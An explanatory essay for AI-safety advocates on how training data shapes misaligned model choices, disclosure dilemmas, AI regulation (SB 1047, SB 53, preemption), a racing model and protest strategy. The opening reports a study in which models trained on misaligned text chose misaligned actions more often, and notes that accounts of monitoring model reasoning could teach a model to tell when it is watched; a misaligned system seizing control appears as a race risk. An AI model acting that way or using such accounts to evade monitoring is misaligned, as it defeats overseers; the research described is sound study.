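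This result depended on when the misaligned text was added. When the researchers added a tenth as much, all at the very end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time. After chatbot training, it still did so 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

Answering a two-choice question is very different from acting in the world, and models this small can't carry out the complicated deception that worries researchers most. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The aligned documents also closely resembled the test, and stories about kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the improvement from 45% to 31% doesn't measure how much harm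 the frightening stories did.

One more essay about AI risk is very unlikely to change a model's behaviour. The main experiment added about five billion tokens of misaligned text, equivalent to at least half a million essays of 5,000 words. But a good essay may change what people do about the risk. Developers are far better placed to fix the problem, because they can add good examples late in training without asking anyone to stop writing. Tice and colleagues found that adding them at that stage gave most of the benefit.

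Writers can still help with little effort. Many of the useful documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so an article on how AI might go wrong could also describe what a well-behaved system would do. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning are more concerning, because a model could use them to learn how to tell when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues think developers may need to filter these accounts out. Authors could make that easier by labelling them clearly.

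### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each release the same information, it may get out even if most of them are cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imagined case in which a group of vaccine researchers accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

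Nobody in this story is selfish or unusually careless. In the paper's model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action to society, and each estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error. They act if their estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, so that *V* is negative, a person acts by mistake when their error is larger than −*V*. Writing *p* for the chance of this,

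chance that at least one person acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of acting by mistake, and the chance that at least one of five people does is 58%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

Suppose ten research groups make the same discovery. If it is harmful, each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If it is beneficial, each has a 90% chance of recognising that. Whether the discovery gets published depends heavily on the rule the groups follow.

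| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful discovery | Chance of publishing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish alone | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

A unanimity rule prevents nearly all harmful disclosures but also blocks about two-thirds of the good ones, because the most pessimistic group decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A research programme that lets any one reviewer block publication will have this problem.

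Majority rule looks almost perfect here only because the groups make independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same risk assessment, they will all be wrong whenever it is wrong, so a harmful discovery has a 10% chance of publication under every rule. A vote is therefore more reliable when the groups reach their own judgements before hearing the others'.

Voting on whether to reveal a finding is also awkward, because the voters may need to know the finding. Bostrom and colleagues describe alternatives. A researcher can try to predict how a majority of those able to publish would vote, and follow that prediction. Or they can require a larger apparent benefit before acting alone, because their decision matters only if nobody else has published, and the others' silence may mean that they saw a danger. For example, if four people could act, and both the true value of acting and the errors in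 their estimates typically vary by one unit, each should act only if their own estimate is above about one unit.

### When conformity does more harm

Bostrom and colleagues raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own advice. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those people would have gone against him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as examples of people who did good by defying those around them. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who opposes a disclosure should point to a specific harm.

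The essay is right that the unilateralist's curse alone is a poor reason for silence. But Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose goals differed from theirs, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about the facts. Ellsberg's case was at least partly like theirs, since many of his colleagues had worked on the policies that the Pentagon Papers discredited. Famous examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right.

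An employee who discovers that an AI company is hiding a dangerous fault is in a position more like Ellsberg's. Colleagues who know about the fault may lose their jobs or shares if it comes out, so the fact that they agree to keep quiet is weak evidence that silence is best for the public. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a real or imagined vote could include the people the decision would affect. The employee could also go to a regulator or an independent expert first, to get a second opinion without telling everyone. One commenter on the LessWrong essay advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which works for most researchers as long as they have someone trustworthy to act with.

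### Publish, delay, share or withhold

Most alignment research should be public. A safety method that outsiders can't test may create false confidence, and other researchers may waste years repeating work they can't see. Tice and colleagues released their models and their invented documents, including the misaligned ones. They acknowledged that someone could use the documents to make a model worse, but called the effect modest and said there were simpler ways to do it. The 74% result makes "modest" doubtful. The second argument is better, because if there are simpler ways, the release gives a malicious developer little that they didn't already have.

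Delay makes sense when people can use the time to prepare. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. Similarly, an AI researcher who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards could wait to publish it until developers have had time to repair them. The researcher could set the length of the wait in advance, because a delay without a date or a task to complete can easily become permanent.

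Sharing with selected groups is defensible when a few organisations can use a finding to protect everyone else, and at least some of them are independent enough to say if the finding is wrong. The list should be short because each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If 20 people receive a finding and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 33%. Scientific journals have a milder version of this system. After they published two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and take outside advice.

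Withholding a finding altogether needs the strongest justification. The harm should be severe and hard to reverse, the finding should add little to anyone's safety, and other people should be unlikely to discover it soon. The last condition often fails. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction. He at first decided to tell nobody, but he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. He had gained a little time by keeping quiet, but fear of a rival changed his mind, much as it motivated OpenAI's founders.

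Secrecy also takes decisions away from the public. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. Publishing it may have helped other countries build the bomb, but the complaint was reasonable, and it applies to AI companies that alone know what their systems can do. Citizens can debate a danger without the technical details. A researcher who withholds a method can usually still disclose that the danger exists, how serious it seems and who has checked the evidence.

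## Choosing what to ask lawmakers for

When people learn that a technology is dangerous, some will want a law to address the danger, and advocates have to decide what it should require. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides ways to promote beneficial AI into two types. Extrinsic measures, such as licensing laws, use constraints or incentives to get developers to build beneficial AI even if they don't want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to, for example by establishing a professional norm against releasing untested models.

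Baum warns that an extrinsic measure can fail or backfire depending on how people react to it. Most dog owners obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, even though the laws are rarely enforced. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. If engineers resented an AI law, their companies might do only the legal minimum and leave the work to lawyers instead of safety researchers.

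These comparisons only suggest what might happen. Baum took examples from other fields because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, and the flag example rests on a common belief rather than a measured effect. Companies also answer to investors and customers, not just their engineers. Some of those engineers already want stricter rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. A law can help these employees because it also binds the competitors their employers fear.

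### Five measures compared

Advocates mostly choose among five measures. Transparency rules require developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, and audits let outsiders check developers' claims. Liability makes developers pay for harm. Licensing requires them to get permission before training or releasing certain systems, and a pause stops some kinds of development. The entries below are judgements.

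| Measure | Main benefit | Can lawmakers reverse it? | Main difficulty in enforcing it | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The public and regulators learn of dangers sooner | Yes, easily | Companies can exploit vague definitions | Lowest |
| Audits | Outsiders can catch false or mistaken claims | Yes, easily | Auditors need standards, access and independence | Moderate |
| Liability | Developers have more reason to prevent harm | Yes, for future harm | Victims must prove the cause, and the developer may go bankrupt | High |
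| Licensing | A regulator can stop a dangerous release | Partly, since licensed companies may defend it | The regulator needs enough experts to assess every system | High |
| Pause | Safety research and government get time to catch up | Yes, but not the benefits lost in the meantime | Someone must detect secret development, including abroad | Highest |

Transparency is the easiest request to defend when nobody knows how dangerous AI will be. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish how far AI is automating their own research, which would help outsiders forecast progress. But disclosure reduces risk only if somebody acts on it and companies know what to disclose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 US law on reporting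 cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Advocates should therefore try to get the definition into the bill itself.

Audits raise a similar question about what to measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate at which the head of a technology trade group said lawmakers must first decide what standard an auditor would apply. Auditors could start by checking whether each company follows its own published safety plan. That needs no agreed standard of safety, though a company could pass by publishing an undemanding plan. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised another problem, that companies may choose and pay their own auditors.

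Licensing is more practical for AI than for most industries because so few companies would need a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten US firms that build "frontier" (the most advanced) systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests tying official approval to the computing power a developer uses. A weaker alternative is to require a test before release without letting the government block the release over the results. The Institute for Security and Technology examines one such proposal, which would let a developer go ahead if the government's testers missed their deadline. The requirement would do little if the government had too few testers to finish on time.

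An emergency power is a middle option between testing and licensing. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. An emergency power might provoke less resistance than licensing, because most companies would never receive an order. But officials would have to recognise the danger in time, and the bill would prevent any other federal body from restricting a model on the same grounds.

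### Arguments for and against a pause

The main argument for a pause is that AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several ways a race could end in catastrophe, including a misaligned system taking control or a country starting a war to prevent a rival from building the most powerful AI first. They argue against racing rather than for a complete stop, but their case also supports slowing down.

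The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, they get 2 each. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is dangerous even for the winner. If that danger lowered the lone racer's score from 4 to 2, for instance, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. Ways to check what the other side is doing would then be especially valuable.

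A pause might also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their opponents' argument that researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and that powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. The AI agents that found better training methods for known alignment failures support the second point, at least where a simple score exists. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds that strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight and delay AI's benefits.

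Companies can also keep buying chips during a pause, so progress afterwards could be faster than before. Much therefore depends on how the time is used. A government could hire inspectors and pass laws that remain in force when development resumes. Campaigners who ask for a pause should say what would end it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it has worked, and it will probably end when political support runs out.

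### Gan's model of competing laboratories

Companies often object that if they slow down alone, a rival will win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, preprint, November 2026) models this objection mathematically. In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes all later systems safer. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

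Each laboratory then has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. Speeding up increases the danger to everyone, but the laboratory counts only its own losses. It also improves the laboratory's chance of taking the prize from its rivals, although the prize doesn't get any bigger. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, no laboratory can get ahead by speeding up, and the pace can be set with everyone's losses in mind.

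Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before it is worth accepting. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe:

racing laboratory: (3 × 0.25%) + (2 × 0.5 × 7.5%) ≈ 8.3% a month

common rule: 0.25% a month

The 0.25% is what the laboratories as a group lose by receiving their profits a month later. A racing laboratory's figure starts at three times that, or 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the group's losses from a catastrophe. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, the product of two rivals, a prize worth half the industry's total value, and a 7.5% measure of how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. The total is 8.25%, so a racing laboratory demands 33 times as much safety as the group would in return for a month's delay.

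In the main scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under the common rule. The laboratories spend 5% of their computing power on safety unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Scenario | Computing power for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace alone | 35% at each rival | 57% |
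| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with 25% for safety | Not reported | 4.1% |

Compulsory safety spending helps, but the racing laboratories respond by shifting computing power from serving customers to capabilities research. This risk compensation, described earlier, cancels part of the improvement. With the same safety spending, the common rule lowers the risk to 4.1% because it also controls the pace.

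The common rule, however, is close to a pause, because it cuts capabilities research from half of all computing power to less than a thousandth. If lawmakers would accept only a year's delay, the risk would still be 47%.

If one laboratory slows down alone, the danger falls by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule that held all three to the same pace. Its two rivals still want the prize and create most of the danger. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

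### When delay adds risk

In Gan's model, delay reduces risk only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Each increase in capability adds some risk, and so does each month in which a dangerous system exists. Slower development means more of those months, so delay would increase risk if safety knowledge didn't grow.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and its successor will have a 10% chance each month for three months. If the developer builds the successor immediately, the total risk is about 27%. If it first waits a year and learns nothing, the total rises to 35%, because the first system runs for twelve more months. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. That would lower the successor's monthly risk to 3.6% and the total to about 21%, so waiting would be worthwhile.

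The case for slowing AI development depends on whether safety research can progress without more powerful systems to study. Advocates who ask for a slowdown also have good reason to ask for safety research funding.

The model assumes a race like this and can't be used as evidence that it will happen. The 18-month race and its 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities research. If the race carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. Gan can't fit the model to the assumed race if the risk is below about 12%, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so the risk from one could be higher.

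The model also leaves out foreign competitors and most of the public's gains and losses, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society. Its most useful result for advocates is the comparison between a common rule and one company's restraint, though the size of the difference depends on the model's assumptions.

Gan concludes that if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This conflicts with the advice to share findings that could help capabilities research only sparingly. Gan accepts that real laboratories publish late and keep some results private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. A law that required only partial disclosure might therefore lose most of the slowdown while still spreading the findings.

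### California's first attempt, and the law that followed

California has tried both a strict law and a milder one. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut its model down completely. It couldn't have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

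OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies and engineers out of the state. Other critics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared the bill would hurt open models, because developers might be held responsible for what other people did with downloaded copies. In response, Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and removed a proposed new regulator. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

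The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Narrow coverage can't have been his only reason for the veto, since SB 53 was at least as narrow. The two bills differed mainly in what they required.

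| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and large developers must publish it |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
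| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain what they are doing about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases. SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. A company that had spent $500 million on computing for a model could have been fined $50 million for a first violation.

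New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. However, New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator.

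### Did the failed bill help or hurt?

SB 1047 seems to have helped produce SB 53. When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for advanced AI. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow it. Legislators also had tested language from the failed bill and knew which parts companies would fight hardest. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate, though nobody knows whether California would have passed a transparency law without the earlier fight.

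SB 1047 may also have provoked resistance. Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of the bill, later helped to fund Leading the Future, the network of political committees that opposes AI regulation. OpenAI's argument for federal rules resembles the industry's current case against state laws. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025. Companies would probably have organised against that many bills even without SB 1047.

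A milder request doesn't always avoid strong opposition, either. In early 2026 Fiefia proposed a law in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Like SB 53, it didn't ban dangerous releases. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, then failed in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary.

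So SB 1047 probably did both, but the evidence that it helped is stronger. Its veto led directly to the expert report and then to SB 53, whereas the industry had many other reasons to organise. Advocates could still learn from the objections by putting a bill's transparency duties in a separate part from any unpopular measure, so that those duties can survive if the rest fails.

### Acting early or waiting

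Lawmakers who act early regulate a technology they don't yet understand, often through a proxy such as computing power. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes "governance misspecification", in which a rule stops working because its proxy no longer tracks the danger. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations because a dangerous ability takes that many to train in 2024, and better methods halve the amount each year. By 2026 a developer needs only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law no longer covers its model. A threshold can also become too broad if it covers systems that turn out to be harmless.

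In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend a compromise in which the government avoids heavy regulation for now but builds up its ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They also point out that a precautionary approach gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing against audits or incident reports, which would help reduce that uncertainty.

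Waiting also gives political opposition time to grow. As an industry grows, it has more money to spend on opposing rules, and more workers and customers who depend on it. In 2024, the opponents of SB 1047 had no network like Leading the Future. A disaster might make legislators act despite this opposition, but they would then write the rules in a hurry. Regulators also need time after a law passes, as in the four-year argument over which cyberattacks must be reported.

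An early AI law can be replaced before it has done much good, so its supporters need to keep defending it after it passes. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Those who favour waiting worry about the opposite problem, that bad rules will persist. This sometimes happens, because companies that have paid to comply may not want newer competitors to avoid the same expense.

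The best timing depends on the measure. Legislators can create reporting duties and hire experts now, since both take time to become useful and do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. They can put numerical thresholds in regulations that an agency reviews every year, instead of in the law. Stricter measures could start only when a developer's system reaches a specified dangerous ability, though someone must be able to test for it. An expiry date limits how long a bad rule lasts, but it also lets opponents end a good one by not renewing it.

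### One national rule or many state laws

The state laws have led to a dispute over whether federal rules should override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to restrict these laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), his executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president can't cancel state laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were still passing AI laws.

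In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to override state AI rules that it considered too burdensome. That June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill much longer than their later FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while still letting them regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the industry would use the ban to challenge state laws in court.

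July's FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would make it harder for states to pass more laws like SB 53 and Fiefia's bill, which both rely heavily on transparency and incident reporting. States could still protect children, for example, or regulate the businesses that use AI.

The situation changed again when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new outline proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The earlier versions would have barred states from adding stricter rules in the areas the bill covered. By the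 start of December, Trahan hadn't released the full text of the new version.

The best argument for a single national rule is that AI companies serve the whole country and a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state. States may also define the same product differently or impose conflicting requirements. In the December debate, Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, gave the example of laws that require companies to check ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He added that these conflicts hurt small businesses most. A national rule would also give people in states with no AI law the same protection as Californians.

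Some of these arguments are weaker for the laws discussed here. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file two kinds of safety report. CCIA's economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

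The best argument for state laws is that they are already in place, while there is no comprehensive federal law. States can also try different approaches and respond to new dangers sooner. Fiefia, who thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, still opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The concern isn't limited to Democratic states. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes a law professor who thought the administration's plan could remove parts of a Texas law that passed with bipartisan support.

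An advocate could reasonably accept preemption in exchange for strong federal duties, if the law overrides state laws only on the subjects it regulates. The preemption and the duties should also expire together, as they would have in the June draft, so that states aren't left without power after the federal duties end. A federal minimum that states can exceed is safer for the public than a limit they can't, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want, and somebody has to decide which state laws are stricter. It's easy to see that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days, but comparing two different kinds of audit would be much harder.

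Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some progress but wasn't sure how comprehensive it would be. State legislatures will therefore probably remain more promising places to seek new rules in 2027. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill.

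## Choosing between advising officials and building a public movement

Even a well-drafted bill needs legislators who want to pass it. Advocates can try to persuade them privately, through expert advice, staff placed in government and negotiation, or they can organise enough voters to make ignoring AI politically risky. Until recently, most people working on AI safety chose the private route. The two routes compete for money and staff, and each can also damage the other. Officials may stop listening to experts they associate with an embarrassing protest, and experts may bargain away what the protesters were asking for.

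### What private advice achieved, and why it became harder

Private advice had its greatest success in Britain in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met prominent safety advocates several times. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of Britain's AI safety institute and the summit at Bletchley. Other countries then set up similar institutes. Inside AI companies, according to Transformer, safety researchers have persuaded their employers to set aside significant computing power for alignment work.

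Leicht argued in 2025 that the conditions behind these successes no longer existed. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed briefings, so advocates could explain the technology and urge caution in the same meeting. Two years later politicians thought they understood it. They could also quickly search for an expert's position on SB 1047, California's failed safety bill, and many no longer saw the experts as neutral.

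He also thought the advisers had little political support. People told pollsters they favoured safety rules, but didn't name AI safety when asked which issues mattered most. Neither US party had made it part of its platform, and Democrats did little to defend President Biden's executive order on AI after Trump took office.

Advice can still work when a politician asks for it, as it did when Governor Newsom's expert group shaped SB 53. An adviser can also revise a recommendation within a day if the technology changes. But a policy agreed in private has few defenders when a new government takes office.

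### What protest groups have achieved

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes its growth into an international network with local chapters. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation that forbids its members to break the law. She expelled two people who wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI.

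The protests have been small. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, partly because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day demonstration. In March 2026 he organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd there at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men.

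These groups have won press coverage, and PauseAI US combined a demonstration at the US Capitol in April 2026 with meetings with members of Congress. It is much harder to name a law or a company decision that the protests produced. Their supporters point to older movements instead. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, cites the British campaign against slavery, in which a small group lobbied Parliament while public support grew. But that campaign took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to get the slave trade banned, and full abolition took about another three decades, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

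### The Senate vote of July 2025

The AI industry's clearest political defeat came from people who mostly were neither advising officials nor building a public movement. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a little-noticed clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

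The White House and the leaders of both chambers backed the moratorium. Its supporters in the Senate tied it to federal broadband subsidies, which a state could lose for enforcing its own AI rules. Opponents then had a few weeks to organise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks of the right and the left among the opponents. The Markup (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

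Their reasons differed. Governors wanted to keep their powers, and Tennessee's politicians wanted to protect musicians from imitations of their voices. Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to lawmakers with other bereaved parents. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's popular right-wing show and asked viewers to call their senators. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press.

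Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, nearly saved it. He agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after Bannon and others complained to her office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed deleting the clause. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, after 4 a.m. on July 1.

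That count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to delete the clause. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written by a supporter of the moratorium, attributes the margin to an agreement to drop the subject for the sake of the wider bill. The head of one children's advocacy group said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. The campaign's achievement was to win over the few Republicans whose votes Cruz needed. After that, the others had no reason to hold out.

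Davis and the governors organised this opposition, though people sometimes call it spontaneous. The AI safety movement did not sponsor it. Most of these groups had their own members and had existed long before anyone worried about chatbots, so the moratorium's supporters couldn't plausibly call them a front. AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, but PauseAI played a much smaller part in the campaign than Bannon did.

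Later that year, supporters of a ban tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, and a similar alliance opposed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, reports that more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the ban, as did faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Congress dropped the proposal. Both victories blocked a proposal, which is easier for a mixed alliance than passing a law, because a governor and a bereaved mother can oppose the same clause without agreeing on what should replace it.

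### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Two months after the Senate vote, Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged funders not to try to turn this public support into an organised movement. His argument has five main premises:

1. Useful requests for AI policy keep changing, and a mass movement can't change its demands quickly.
2. Nobody can see the risk from AI falling, so leaders can't show members that a new direction is working.
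3. Causes with more popular appeal will take the movement over.
4. If funders build the movement, politicians will treat even genuine public support as artificial.
5. The movement's extremists and mistakes will discredit the experts.

Leicht points out that a movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. He compares it to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but couldn't then unite them behind another. Modest measures such as whistleblower protection change less often, but they don't draw large protests.

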